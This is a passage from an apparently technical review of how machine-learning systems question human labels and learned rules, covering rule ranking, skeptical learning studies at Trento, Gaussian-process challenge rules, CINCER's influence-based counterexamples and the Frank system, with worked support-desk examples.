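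A bad rule for quantities passed even this test, because it matched only two of the unseen passages and was right both times. The rule turned out to match case numbers such as 1432/03 as well, and its F1 score on the final test was 0.057. To guard against such rules, Kovács and colleagues rank rules by the lower end of the Wilson interval. With a 95 per cent interval, a rule that is right twice out of two gets 0.34, and one that is right 95 times out of 100 gets 0.89.

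The finished set of 22 rules found 72 per cent of the personal information in full court decisions, while a neural network trained on the same kind of data found 92 per cent. But a person can read and correct the rules, and they take less than a millisecond per passage to run, compared with about 1.5 seconds for querying a language model.

A rule can fit nearly all the examples and still be wrong. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a language model had to work out hidden rules from labelled sets of objects. Its proposed rules fit about 90 per cent of the evidence on average, but only 44 per cent of them were logically equivalent to the true rule. A statistical model built for such problems found an equivalent rule 82 per cent of the time.

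### Can people judge a rule by reading it?

Boecking and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that people can check a learned rule, but participants only had to judge whether a single word predicted a positive or negative review better than chance. Someone who can do that may not be able to tell whether a rule with several conditions is right 95 per cent of the time or 75 per cent.

Reviewers have also approved most of the rules that language models wrote for a harder task. In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), a language model wrote rules for distinguishing easily confused categories of queries on the shopping site Flipkart. The three researchers each reviewed a random 50 rules alongside example queries, and accepted 87 per cent on average. But they were judging their own system's output, and a rule they accepted may still be imprecise. They recommend that experts approve the rules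 before they are used where mistakes would be serious.

In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked ten outside security specialists to assess rules that language models had written for detecting attacks in network traffic. Large models consistently wrote rules in valid syntax, but the specialists considered them only partly fit for use because many were too general and 12 per cent of cases contained errors of logic. An automatic syntax check would not have caught either problem. The specialists saw the models as an aid to drafting and checking rules, but did not trust them to write rules independently.

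Reading rules is most useful for finding ones that rely on the wrong thing, like "title = Mr". This also came up in a study of software for qualitative coding, in which researchers sort texts into themes they develop as they read. Eight people worked for 30 minutes each with a manual tool, one that suggested themes without explanation, and one that showed the rules behind its suggestions. Seven ranked the version with visible rules first for learning about the data, and five ranked it first for usefulness. One participant noticed that it grouped texts quite well but relied on phrases like "seems like", which the suggested themes alone would not have revealed. However, six participants found the manual tool easiest to use, and the rules worked poorly for abstract themes such as "atmosphere".

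Reading a rule doesn't reveal how common its exceptions are. An employee who reads the rule about "down" may well think of "pay down" and "cut down", but can't tell whether such phrases account for four of the 400 matches or 140. Checking a sample of the matches gives an estimate. Reading is still necessary, because a rule like "title = Mr" may pass every check on today's records and fail when new customers join. The desk should therefore have someone read each rule and also check a random sample of its matches.

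If the employee finds a pattern in the mistakes, editing the rule is better than rejecting it. Suppose 25 of the 40 wrong matches contain "pay down" or "cut down". Excluding those phrases leaves 375 matches with 15 errors, which raises the precision from 90 to 96 per cent. In a preliminary study by Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019), users added and removed conditions in learned rules, and the resulting model appeared to work better on new data. The employee should check an edited rule on fresh messages, because it will do well on the ones that prompted the edit.

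The desk can also test whether employees understand a rule before they approve it. In *Editable XAI* (2026), 14 people built and edited rules, then predicted what a model trained with those rules would do. An employee could similarly predict whether a rule applies to each of a few messages. Anyone who predicts that the original rule won't apply to "I'd like to pay down my balance" has misread it.

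## When should the system question a label, and do people then correct it?

If an employee labels an outage report as routine, a classifier trained on that label may misclassify similar messages. Skeptical learning aims to catch such mistakes before they enter the training data by having the system question labels that seem wrong. The system treats the employee's reply as final and trains on it.

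Zeni, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge* (2019). Students labelled each half hour of readings from their own phones with where they had been. Only the student could supply some of these labels, because a map doesn't show which flat is the student's home. But people who answer the same question every half hour can be inattentive, misremember, or prefer not to report where they were.

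### Confidence times past accuracy

The system decides whether to challenge by comparing the classifier's record with the annotator's. Zhang (2022), in *Personal Context Recognition from Sensors*, a thesis by one of the method's inventors, gives the rule. The system issues a challenge if

classifier's confidence × classifier's past accuracy > θ × annotator's past accuracy

The classifier's past accuracy is how often it has been right when predicting this class, and the annotator's is how often they have been right when choosing the label they gave. The classifier starts at 0 and the annotator at 1, so the system does not challenge anyone at first. The threshold θ was 0.2 in Zhang's experiments.

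Suppose the support desk's classifier predicts "urgent" with a confidence of 0.7, and 60 per cent of its urgent predictions have been right. Its score is 0.42. The employee chose "routine", and 90 per cent of the employee's routine labels have been right. The bar for a challenge is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the system challenges the label. With θ at 0.5 the bar would be 0.45, and the system would accept it. A θ of 0.2 therefore makes the system quick to challenge, because the classifier only has to reach a fifth of the annotator's record. (Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2025), in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, use a variant that also takes account of the model's confidence in the annotator's label.)

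The system goes through three stages:

1. In training, it asks for every label and accepts every answer. This stage ends when the classifier's score has cleared the bar for a challenge on more than 10 per cent of the items.
2. In refinement, it still asks for every label but challenges the suspicious ones. This stage ends when fewer than 10 per cent of the predictions have a score of 0.2 or less.
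3. In regular use, it asks only about items with a score of 0.2 or less, and shows its own prediction with the question. It can still challenge the answers.

Different labels don't always conflict. If a student chooses "library" and the classifier predicts "university", the system treats the answers as compatible and stores the broader one. When the labels do conflict, the student sees both and can keep their own, switch to the system's or choose a third.

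Most of the checking has to happen in the second stage. In the third, the system asks for a label only if the score is at most 0.2, and challenges the answer only if the score is above 0.2 times the annotator's past accuracy. It can therefore challenge an annotator whose past accuracy is 0.9 only when the score is between 0.18 and 0.2. If past accuracy is 0.5, the range is still only 0.1 to 0.2.

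### How many of the students' labels were wrong?

The data came from 72 students at the University of Trento who ran an app called i-Log for two weeks. In the first week, the app asked them every half hour what they were doing, where and with whom, and they answered 17,207 of the 27,111 requests. The researchers checked the reported locations against the phones' GPS data. They identified the university from maps of its buildings. To find a student's home, they grouped the places that the student had labelled as home and took the one where the student spent most nights. Everywhere else counted as "other".

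By this check, 65 of the 72 students had mislabelled more than 10 per cent of their locations, and about half had mislabelled 30 per cent or more. A later analysis by Zhang, Zeni and colleagues (2022), in *Skeptical Learning*, also covered means of transport and found somewhat fewer errors:

| Share of labels that were wrong | Share of students |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10% | 21.6% |
| 10–25% | 51.4% |
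| 25% or more | 27.0% |

These percentages match 8, 19 and 10 people out of 37, so the later analysis probably left out about half of the students.

Both counts may be too high, because the check is imperfect. The GPS positions were accurate only to about 108 metres on average. A student who lived in a flat during the week and with parents at weekends might call both places home, but the check recognised only one. Zhang also measured whether students gave the same label each time they were in the same place. The students averaged 0.69 on a scale where 1 means they always did, while random labels scored 0.15. Some of the "mistakes" may therefore be a student's settled way of naming places. Questioning a label can prompt a student to correct a slip, but a student who thinks of two places as home has no reason to change the answer.

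### Results with simulated replies

Zhang tested the method on the 42 students who had mislabelled more than 20 per cent of their locations. Data collection had already ended, so a program answered the challenges in place of the students and always gave the location from the GPS check. With three classes (home, university and other), challenges raised the classifier's F1 score from 0.38 to 0.51 but required slightly more questions. With the 13 detailed labels that students could choose from, such as "canteen" and "study hall", the score rose from 0.26 to 0.34.

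The simulation shows how much perfect replies could help even a random forest, which combines decision trees and is fairly robust to label noise.

Zhang and colleagues compared skeptical learning with three other policies, again with perfect replies. One never challenged, one challenged every label, and one discarded any item on which the classifier and the student disagreed. Compared with never challenging, skeptical learning was only slightly better for students with few errors, but it raised the F1 score by 0.20 for those with more than 25 per cent wrong labels. Challenging every label worked best, but skeptical learning came reasonably close with only 13 to 23 per cent as many challenges. Discarding disputed items was the worst policy for every group. It leaves the classifier with labels it would have predicted anyway, so the classifier has little chance to learn from its mistakes.

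These scores all use the GPS check as the standard. When Zhang scored the predictions against the students' own labels instead, the challenges made the results worse. This is to be expected, because the challenges had made the training data less like the students' own labelling. Whether this counts as harm depends on what the classifier is for. The desk wants labels that match the contract if a contract defines which messages are urgent. But if the classifier sorts one manager's inbox, the manager's own idea of "urgent" is the standard, and challenges based on anyone else's would be a nuisance.

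The benefit also varied greatly between students. Zhang describes four types, each illustrated by one student:

| Type | The student's labels | Effect of challenges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inattentive | Often wrong and inconsistent | Large improvement |
| Predictable | Often wrong, but in a consistent way | Large improvement after a slow start |
| Reliable | Mostly right | Little effect |
| "Tricksy" | "Home" far more often than was true | Almost none, because the system rarely challenged |

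The last type shows a limit of the method. A classifier that learns from one person's labels can detect a mistake only if it departs from that person's usual pattern. The "tricksy" student's false reports were so regular that the classifier learned to predict them. GPS data would have exposed them by showing "home" in too many locations, but Zhang had withheld the GPS data from the system to use in the check. At the support desk, an employee who labels every complaint from one customer as routine could mislead the classifier in the same way. Another employee's labels, or a written rule about that customer, would be more likely to reveal the problem.

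### Two rules based on Gaussian processes

In some of the simulations, a long run of identical labels made the classifier so confident that it stopped asking questions and kept predicting the same place. Random forests are prone to this because they can be very confident about items unlike their training data. An overconfident system may never ask about a new place, and may keep challenging a person who is right.

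*Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2020) replaced the random forest with Gaussian processes and dropped the three stages. Each class has its own Gaussian process, trained to give a score of 1 to items in that class and 0 to all others. For a new item, each process predicts a score with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted class is the one with the highest mean. All the processes share the same σ because it depends on how close the item is to labelled items, not on their labels.

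The system first decides whether to ask for a label. It treats a score above 0 as support for a class, so it needs the probability that the predicted class's score f is below 0. Since f is normally distributed, (f − μ)/σ follows the standard normal distribution. The score is below 0 when this quantity is below −μ/σ. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal value is below z, the chance of this is Φ(−μ/σ), which equals

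1 − Φ(μ/σ)

The system asks at random with this probability, so it will still ask occasionally even when its model is overconfident. A low mean or a large σ makes a question more likely.

If the person's label differs from the prediction, the system decides whether to challenge it. Let δ be the mean for the predicted class minus the mean for the person's class. The difference between the two scores is normally distributed around δ. If its standard deviation is σ, the same steps show that the predicted class has the higher score with probability

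Φ(δ/σ)

and the system issues a challenge with that probability.

Suppose the desk's system predicts "urgent" with a mean of 0.8, and the employee's choice, "routine", has a mean of 0.2. Then δ is 0.6. The table compares a message that closely resembles labelled ones (σ = 0.3) with a less familiar message (σ = 1).

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the system asks for a label | 0.4% | 21.2% |
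| Chance that it challenges "routine" | 97.7% | 72.6% |
| Chance that it does both | 0.4% | 15.4% |

The system would almost certainly challenge the label of the familiar message, but it hardly ever asks for that label. If employees label only the items the system asks about, most challenges will concern ones it is fairly unsure about. If employees label everything, the second row applies to every disagreement, and the system challenges labels much more often.

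The formula for challenges has a minor flaw. Bontempelli and colleagues treat the scores for different classes as independent but use σ as the standard deviation of the difference between two scores, when it should be √2σ. Correcting this lowers the chances of a challenge from 97.7 to 92.1 per cent and from 72.6 to 66.4 per cent.

More importantly, the predicted class always has the highest mean, so δ is never negative when the person's class is one the system already knows. Φ(δ/σ) is then at least 0.5, so any disagreement that reaches this test has at least an even chance of leading to a challenge, even if the system can barely classify the message. For a message unlike anything labelled so far, every mean is close to 0. The system then asks for a label about half the time, and challenges about half of the answers that differ from its prediction, which is little more than a guess.

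The rule also ignores the annotator's past accuracy, which was half of the original comparison. Suppose an employee is right about 95 per cent of messages and the classifier about 70 per cent, with two classes and independent errors. Out of 1,000 messages, they disagree on 320. The employee is wrong on 35 of these (0.05 × 0.7 × 1,000) and right on 285, or 89 per cent. A system that challenges at least half of all disagreements would mostly question correct labels. With two classes, the classifier is more likely than the employee to be right in a disagreement only if it is more accurate on messages of that kind.

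Bontempelli and colleagues compared the new method with the random forest and with versions of it that challenged every label or none. In the first test, the systems sorted artificial data points into six classes. A simulated annotator gave a wrong label either 10 or 40 per cent of the time. When the annotator was challenged over a wrong label, it was wrong again at the same rate, so challenging every label would cut the share of wrong labels from 10 to 1 per cent, or from 40 to 16 per cent. The annotator always kept a correct label when challenged, so an unnecessary challenge could waste a question without adding an error.

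At 10 per cent noise, the new method's F1 score was almost the same as with constant challenges, and at 40 per cent it was close. It needed fewer challenges in both cases. It always scored higher than the version that never challenged, but it asked 10 to 20 more questions.

The random forest did better, by about 5 per cent, only when noise was low and the classes arrived in random order. Otherwise, it either asked for nearly every label or, when the researchers limited its questions, soon stopped asking. It did worst when the points arrived one class at a time, because it became confident after seeing mostly the first class.

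The second test used the data from the 72 Trento students, with home, university and other as the classes. The new method again scored between the version that always challenged and the one that never did, and it issued only about 15 challenges. Its F1 score kept rising until about the 200th item, while the random forest's levelled off at about the 70th. The sensor readings were real, but a program with access to the GPS check still stood in for the students.

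### Four weeks with real students

A later study at Trento, *Help the machine to help you* (Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues, 2025), put the challenges to real people. The researchers recruited students by email to install the i-Log app on their own Android phones. Of the 77 who did, 58 contributed sensor data and answers. Anyone who completed at least 75 per cent of the questions received €30, and three of the most active students won €100 each.

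Each student had a separate classifier, which learned only from that student's data. The study lasted four weeks:

| Week | During the day | At 7 pm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Where are you now?" every 30 minutes | Nothing |
| 2 and 3 | The same question every 30 minutes | Challenges to suspicious labels |
| 4 | No questions | A list of predictions, on which the student marks the wrong ones |

The system accepted every label in the first week so that it had data to learn from. In the next two weeks it used the Gaussian-process rule to pick labels to challenge, but saved the challenges for the evening to avoid repeatedly interrupting students. Each challenge gave a time and the system's prediction, and asked whether the prediction was correct. It didn't mention the student's first answer, so a student who answered "no" had to choose a location again, even to repeat that answer.

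On most days, more than half of the challenges went unanswered. Some never reached a phone because it was offline, and others expired before the student replied. Among those that students did answer, 25 per cent ended with the student accepting the system's label. In 80 per cent of the remaining cases, the student repeated the original label. Since the remaining cases were 75 per cent of the total, the full breakdown is:

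| Reply to the challenge | Share of answered challenges |
| --- | --- |
| Accepted the system's label | 25% |
| Repeated the first label (0.75 × 0.80) | 60% |
| Chose a third label (0.75 × 0.20) | 15% |

Bontempelli and colleagues say the students revised their answers in a quarter of cases. The share is 40 per cent if the third labels are included. Some of these changes may be small, such as from one university building to another, since the list had 15 or so detailed options. But if more than half of the challenges got no reply, fewer than one in five of all the challenges sent led to any change.

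The changes did not improve the classifiers. Over the third and fourth weeks, the average F1 score was practically the same as for a version that never challenged anyone. In the final week, the students rated an average of 76 per cent of the predictions as correct. This is only weak evidence that a phone could answer many location questions by itself, because more than half of these evening lists went unanswered, and students had about 30 predictions to check each day and may have marked only some of the mistakes. Students were also at home much of the time, so a classifier that often predicted "home" would have been right fairly often.

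### Why the challenges made no difference

Bontempelli and colleagues think the main reason is that the students were already consistent. They had only one question to answer, about something easy to know, and the study was short. In Zhang's terms, most of them may have been reliable users, for whom challenges do little. All the students came from the information engineering and computer science department, and 90 per cent of the 42 who gave their details were men, so other groups might behave differently.

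The rule for issuing challenges probably contributed. Under this rule, the system challenges at least half of all disagreements over known classes, however weak its case and however reliable the student has been. In this study, the rule also applied to far more labels than its designers had intended. The original method asks for a label only when the system is unsure, but the phones uploaded their sensor data too late for the system to decide this. The researchers therefore removed this step, and the app asked for a label about every half hour for three weeks.

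Removing it meant that the study could not test whether the method reduces the number of questions, which was its main expected benefit for the students. The removal also gave the version without challenges just as many labels to learn from, so a few corrections could make little difference. Being asked 48 times a day may also have worn people out. The number of students uploading sensor data fell from 48 in the first week to 37 in the last.

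Missing sensor readings weakened the predictions. Some students switched sensors off, and some versions of Android didn't work with the app's Bluetooth readings. Gaps in the inputs make it harder for a classifier to tell a wrong label from a right one. The app's classifier had also learned from any mistakes in the first week's labels, when nobody could correct them. CINCER, a related method, deals with such mistakes by showing people the earlier labels that conflict with the new one.

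The students' state of mind is harder to assess. Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have found the challenges irritating and rejected the system's labels without much thought. In *Human-Machine Alignment for Context Recognition in the Wild*, a thesis that describes the same study, Bontempelli (2024) adds that by evening students may have forgotten where they were at a particular time. A student who answered "library" at 10 am and again at 7 pm may have remembered being there or only remembered giving that answer.

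The F1 scores in the field study also depend on the choice of standard, because they treat the students' own labels as correct. In Zhang's simulations, challenges lowered scores measured this way even when every reply was right, so the field study's scores may not reflect some useful corrections. Checking the labels against GPS positions at home and at the university would have been a fairer test of whether the challenges made the labels more accurate.

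### Is an accepted challenge a corrected mistake?

The 25 per cent acceptance rate does not measure how many labels the system corrected. Answering "yes" ended a challenge, while "no" led to another question, so a tired student had a reason to agree. People may also defer to a confident suggestion. An irritated student, however, might reject a correct prediction.

Suppose the support desk's system challenges 100 labels and employees accept its label 25 times. If 25 of the original labels were wrong and employees corrected them all, the desk has 25 fewer errors. If only ten were wrong, and employees corrected those ten but also gave up 15 correct labels, the desk has five more errors than before, with the same acceptance rate. The simulations could not produce this second outcome because their annotators never gave up a correct label.

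Whether challenges help depends on three numbers: the share of challenged labels that are wrong (w), the chance that an employee corrects a wrong label (r), and the chance that an employee gives up a right one (s). Challenges remove more errors than they add if wr is greater than (1 − w)s, which is the same as

w > s/(r + s)

If challenged employees correct 80 per cent of their wrong labels and change 5 per cent of their right ones, challenges reduce errors as long as more than about 6 per cent of the challenged labels are wrong. If they change 20 per cent of their right labels, that threshold rises to 20 per cent. In the earlier example, the employee who is right 95 per cent of the time was wrong in 11 per cent of disagreements with the classifier, so challenging every disagreement would reduce errors in the first case and add errors in the second.

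The desk can estimate all three numbers by having a second employee label a random sample of the challenged messages without seeing the first employee's label or the system's. If few of the first employee's labels are wrong, the desk should raise the threshold for a challenge, or set it separately for each employee as the original rule does. It should also count unanswered challenges, since employees who ignore most of them won't correct many labels, however well the system chooses which ones to challenge.

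## Which past example should the system show when it disagrees?

If the system only asks "are you sure?", the person can correct only the label that prompted the question. Suppose a support desk employee correctly labels "Export has been failing since 9" as urgent. The system predicts "routine" because a colleague mistakenly gave that label to "Export stuck at 0 per cent" in March. The employee checks the new message and keeps "urgent", but the March label stays in the training data and keeps causing wrong predictions and needless challenges. It can also hide new mistakes, because if someone labels the next export failure as routine, the classifier will agree and the system won't question the label.

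If the system shows the March message as a counterexample, the employee can correct whichever label is wrong. In *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021), Teso, Bontempelli and colleagues present CINCER, which they designed to choose such counterexamples. The counterexamples can come from the starting data or from later labels that got past the system's checks.

### When CINCER asks

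CINCER goes through these steps each time a newly labelled message arrives:

1. It takes the classifier's probability for its own prediction and subtracts its probability for the employee's label. The result is the margin.
2. If the margin is below a threshold, it accepts the employee's label.
3. Otherwise, it picks a counterexample from the training data and shows the employee both messages.
4. The employee corrects one label, both or neither, and the system retrains the classifier.

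Suppose the classifier gives the new export message a probability of 0.7 for routine, 0.1 for urgent and 0.2 for spam. The employee chose "urgent", so the margin is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.2, CINCER questions the label. If the probabilities were 0.45 for routine and 0.40 for urgent, the margin would be 0.05 and CINCER would accept the label. Unlike the Gaussian-process rule, it therefore accepts the label in near-ties. Like that rule, it does not consider how often the employee has been right.

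### What makes a good counterexample

Teso and colleagues set three requirements for the counterexample:

- Contrastive: it should explain why the new label looks suspicious. Without it in the training data, the classifier would find the employee's label more plausible.
- Influential: correcting it should improve the classifier as much as possible.
- Pertinent: the person should be able to see what it has to do with the new item.

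The system could show the labelled message most similar to the new one. An employee would understand that choice, but the message may have had almost no effect on the classifier, for example because many other messages support the same prediction, so correcting it would change little. The most influential message may be hard for the employee to relate to the new one. It could be a pasted server log with no visible connection to a failed export.

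To keep the counterexample relevant, CINCER considers only items whose label matches the one it predicted for the new item. In the example, it would look only at messages labelled routine, so the pair always consists of two messages that the system treats as alike but that have different labels. This is a fairly weak guarantee that the conflict will be clear to a person, since two messages can affect the same parts of a classifier without looking alike.

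### Estimating influence without retraining

The direct way to find a contrastive item is to remove one old message, retrain the classifier, measure how much the probability of "urgent" rises for the new message, and repeat for every old message. With 1,000 labelled messages, a single challenge could require up to 1,000 rounds of training.

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a training item without retraining the classifier. Training balances the pulls of all the items on the classifier's parameters, so removing one item shifts the parameters slightly. The size of the shift depends on how firmly the remaining items hold the parameters in place.

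The calculation uses the loss ℓ, which is −ln P, where P is the probability that the classifier gives to an item's label. A wrong or surprising label has a high loss. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how much the loss would change with a small increase in each parameter, and represents the item's pull. The Hessian H is a matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and represents how firmly the training data hold the parameters. If there are n training items, removing an old item shifts the parameters by about

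(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(old)

To find the effect on the new message, the system multiplies this shift by the gradient of P(urgent). Since ℓ = −ln P, that gradient is −P∇ℓ(new). P and n are the same for every candidate, so they don't affect the ranking. CINCER would therefore choose the old item with the highest value of

−∇ℓ(new)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(old)

This is also the standard formula for an old item's influence on the loss of a new one, so the most contrastive item is the most influential one too. But this influence is only on the loss for one suspicious message, and the same item may have little effect on the classifier's overall accuracy.

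To see what the Hessian contributes, suppose a classifier labels messages urgent or routine and has one parameter for the word "failing" and one for "export", where higher values favour "urgent". It gives the new message a 0.1 probability of being urgent. The two candidate messages are both labelled routine, and the classifier gives each a 0.2 probability of being urgent. For this kind of classifier, an item's gradient for each word it contains is the predicted probability of urgent, minus 1 if the item is labelled urgent.

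| Message | Label | Gradient for "failing" | Gradient for "export" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Export has been failing since 9" (new) | Urgent | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| "Login failing on my old phone" | Routine | 0.2 | 0 |
| "Export stuck at 0 per cent" | Routine | 0 | 0.2 |

Without the Hessian, both old messages would score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Suppose "failing" appears in ten times as many labelled messages as "export", so that the Hessian's entries for the two words are 0.01 and 0.001. If we ignore the terms that link the two words, the login message scores 0.18/0.01 = 18 and the export message scores 0.18/0.001 = 180. The export message has ten times the influence because few other labelled messages contain "export". With 1,000 labelled messages, removing it would raise the new message's probability of being urgent by about 0.1 × 180/1,000 = 0.018.

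### Why CINCER replaces the Hessian

For a simple classifier like this one, the loss is shaped like a bowl and the Hessian's diagonal entries are never negative. A neural network's loss has flat areas and ridges, where some of the curvature is close to zero or negative. If the entry for "export" were 0.0001, the March message would score 1,800, but at −0.0001 it would score −1,800. A tiny numerical error could therefore move the best candidate to the bottom of the ranking. If the curvature is exactly zero in some direction, H has no inverse.

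*IMU* (2025), which uses influence functions to make models forget data, summarises an earlier study in which these functions often failed to predict the effect of retraining a deep network. Their accuracy varied with the network's depth and width, among other things. Later papers have defended the method, so its reliability is still disputed.

Wrong labels make the problem worse. In a neural network, the Hessian depends partly on the stored labels, including the ones that CINCER is meant to find. Teso and colleagues therefore replace it with the Fisher information matrix:

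F = average over the training items of E[∇ln P(y) ∇ln P(y)ᵀ]

The system takes the expectation E over every label y that an item could have, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, instead of using the item's stored label. Wrong labels can therefore affect F only through the classifier they helped to train. F is built from squares, so it never has negative curvature, and adding a small constant to its diagonal is enough to make it invertible.

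When the classifier's probabilities match the data well, F is close to H. With noisy labels the match is worse, but Teso and colleagues argue that F still captures useful information about the curvature. They save time by using only the network's final layer, a version they call Top Fisher. The system also computes ∇ℓ(new)ᵀF⁻¹ just once per challenge, then scores each old item with one dot product.

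### Did the counterexamples help?

Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five datasets: income records, breast tumours, newsgroup posts, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They gave 20 per cent of the items wrong labels and trained either a logistic regression or a neural network. They compared CINCER with a version that only challenged the new label, and with one that found a counterexample and deleted it without asking.

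CINCER cleaned more examples than the alternatives and led to better classifiers. Top Fisher did better than both picking the most similar item and a version that left out the curvature. Rankings based on the Fisher matrix also placed more mislabelled items among the top five and ten candidates than the ordinary influence function did.

No person took part. The paper doesn't specify how the simulated supervisor answered, but the set-up implies that it returned the original labels for both items. A counterexample can't mislead such a supervisor, but it might lead a real employee to change a correct new label to match a wrong old one. Each wrong label would then make the other look correct.

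Suppose the system shows an employee 100 pairs. The new label is wrong in 60 of them, the old label is wrong in 30, and both are right in the other 10.

| What the employee does | Errors removed | Errors added | Net reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks only the new label, always correctly | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Checks both labels, always correctly | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Always changes the new label to the system's | 60 | 40 | 20 |

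The experiments compare something like the first two rows, and leave open how close a real desk would be to the third.

*AQuA* (2023), an independent benchmark, compared CINCER with three other ways to detect wrong labels in images, text, tables and time series. CINCER came a close second to SimiFeat, which compares each item's label with those of similar items. The methods differed less when the benchmark measured how well classifiers trained on the cleaned data performed. Most of those classifiers were robust enough to the planted errors that cleaning made no significant difference.

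Removing the items that CINCER flagged could also do harm. It lowered the F1 score from 0.93 to 0.86 on a dataset of car evaluations with no planted errors, although it raised the score from 0.73 to 0.81 on heart-rhythm recordings. AQuA deletes flagged items instead of asking a person about them, so it tests how well CINCER flags errors but not the exchange with a person that Teso and colleagues designed CINCER for.

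In AQuA's tests, errors scattered evenly across the data were among the easiest to detect, while those that depended on an item's class or features were harder. People often make the harder kind. If the desk has labelled every export failure as routine for months, the first correct label will look like the mistake, and the system will have dozens of mislabelled messages to choose from as counterexamples. Correcting one won't be enough, so the desk should search for similar messages and find out why employees chose "routine". Survey participants in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) also suggested looking for the cause in how people had labelled the data, besides removing or relabelling bad items.

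### Finding old errors without a new one

CINCER checks an old label only when a new one conflicts with it. Influence functions can also search the stored labels directly. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranks items by self-influence, the effect that training on an item has on the model's loss for that same item. A correctly labelled item usually has low self-influence because the model can learn its label from similar items. An isolated mistake has high self-influence because similar items have different labels. People can then inspect the items at the top of the list. Unusual items with correct labels also rank high, so a high rank alone isn't enough reason to change a label.

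Another approach measures how each training item affects the loss on a separate set of trusted labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied it to a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers. Human annotators examined 100 choices that the method had flagged and judged 47 of them to be mislabelled. The method is useful for directing an expert's attention, but changing all the flagged labels automatically would have been a mistake, because the annotators did not judge more than half of them to be wrong.

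The trusted set determines which errors the method finds. To look for people who had simply preferred the longer answer, Min and colleagues used a trusted set in which the better answers were short. CINCER doesn't need a trusted set, but it can only find a conflict, so the employee has to decide which label is wrong.

All of this takes a lot of memory and computation with large models. Min and colleagues compressed each item's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes and used an approximation to avoid inverting the Hessian. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found deliberately flipped labels among handwritten digits using a Hessian for the last layer only, but questions whether this would work as well for larger, deeper networks.

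### Frank's four checks

Frank, a system by Mazzoni and colleagues, combines skeptical learning with rules and fairness checks. It is meant for decisions such as whom to promote. A decision tree learns from each of the user's decisions, and Frank runs up to three checks on every new record, in this order:

1. Does a supervisor's rule cover the record? If so, the rule decides the label and the user has no say.
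2. Is there a past record that is identical, or differs only in a sensitive attribute such as sex? If it has a different label, the user must either change the new label or relabel the past record.
3. Does the tree disagree with the user, with enough confidence and a good enough record to justify a challenge? If so, the user can ask for an explanation, then accept the tree's label or refuse it.

Once a check has settled the label, Frank skips the checks below it, so a user never gets contradictory instructions. At regular intervals, Frank also compares how often different groups, such as men and women, have received the favourable label. If there is a gap, it shows the user past decisions to consider relabelling. The user can decline, and Frank leaves alone any label that a rule or a matching record settled.

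The check for matching records is a simple way to select counterexamples. Anyone can understand a pair of job applicants who differ only in sex, and finding the pair doesn't require influence functions. However, the check works only if such pairs exist, which is unlikely when records have many attributes or consist of free text.

When Frank challenges a user's label, it can explain its own prediction with a rule or with examples. A rule comes from the decision tree, such as "if years of experience > 5 and attitude = true, then hire". Examples are records, which can be real or synthetic, that resemble the disputed one and that the tree would give either the label it predicted for that record or the label the user chose.

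A synthetic record can illustrate how the tree behaves, but no person labelled it. If the tree has learned from a wrong label, its synthetic examples will probably repeat the mistake, and the user can't trace them back to the record that caused it. CINCER's counterexamples are always stored items, so the user can correct the source of the disagreement.

### What happens when a perfect expert gives way

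Mazzoni and colleagues tested Frank with simulated users on data about income, criminal reoffending and promotion. One user always gave the right label, one was right 75 per cent of the time, and one chose labels by coin toss. Two others were small classifiers. The "Bayesian" user was based on Naive Bayes, and the "Similarity" user copied the labels of the nearest records it had. Each user labelled 2,000 records per dataset. In different runs, the users accepted every optional suggestion, refused them all or decided at random.

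The table shows the accuracy of the final labels on the income data, known as Adult:

| User | Response to challenges | Plain skeptical learning | Frank with all its checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect expert | Always refuses | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Perfect expert | Random | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Perfect expert | Always accepts | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Coin-tosser | Always refuses | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Coin-tosser | Always accepts | 0.73 | 0.78 |

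Under plain skeptical learning, an expert who always gives way to the system loses 26 percentage points of accuracy, while a coin-tosser who does the same gains 23. Their accuracy ends up nearly the same because the final labels depend almost entirely on the system. About 75 per cent of the people in the dataset belong to the unfavourable class, so giving everyone that label would have been about as accurate. The system also trains on the labels that the user accepts, so if the expert never refuses, it receives hardly any corrections and learns mainly from its own predictions.

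These are extreme users, and Mazzoni and colleagues set a low threshold so that challenges would be frequent. Still, the results show that the same suggestions can help a poor annotator and harm a good one, an effect that an average over all annotators would hide.

Frank lowers the perfect expert's accuracy even when the expert refuses every suggestion, because the rules and the check for matching records are compulsory. In the income data, part of this loss is deliberate. The original labels favour men, and Frank reduced the gap between the shares of men and women with a favourable label from 21 percentage points to 3. Mazzoni and colleagues argue that matching very biased data doesn't make a decision right, so not all of the drop in accuracy from 1.00 to 0.83 reflects mistakes. The drop to 0.74 under plain skeptical learning lacks this justification because that method isn't designed to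 reduce bias, although it also narrowed the gap.

### Does an explanation make people right, or just make them agree?

In a further test, the Bayesian and Similarity users asked for explanations. Each explanation consisted of five synthetic examples and counterexamples, and the users accepted Frank's suggestion if they agreed with more than half of them. For comparison, the same users also accepted suggestions at random.

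| User and data | Accepted at random | Accepted after explanations | Accuracy at random | Accuracy with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian, income | 52% | 94% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
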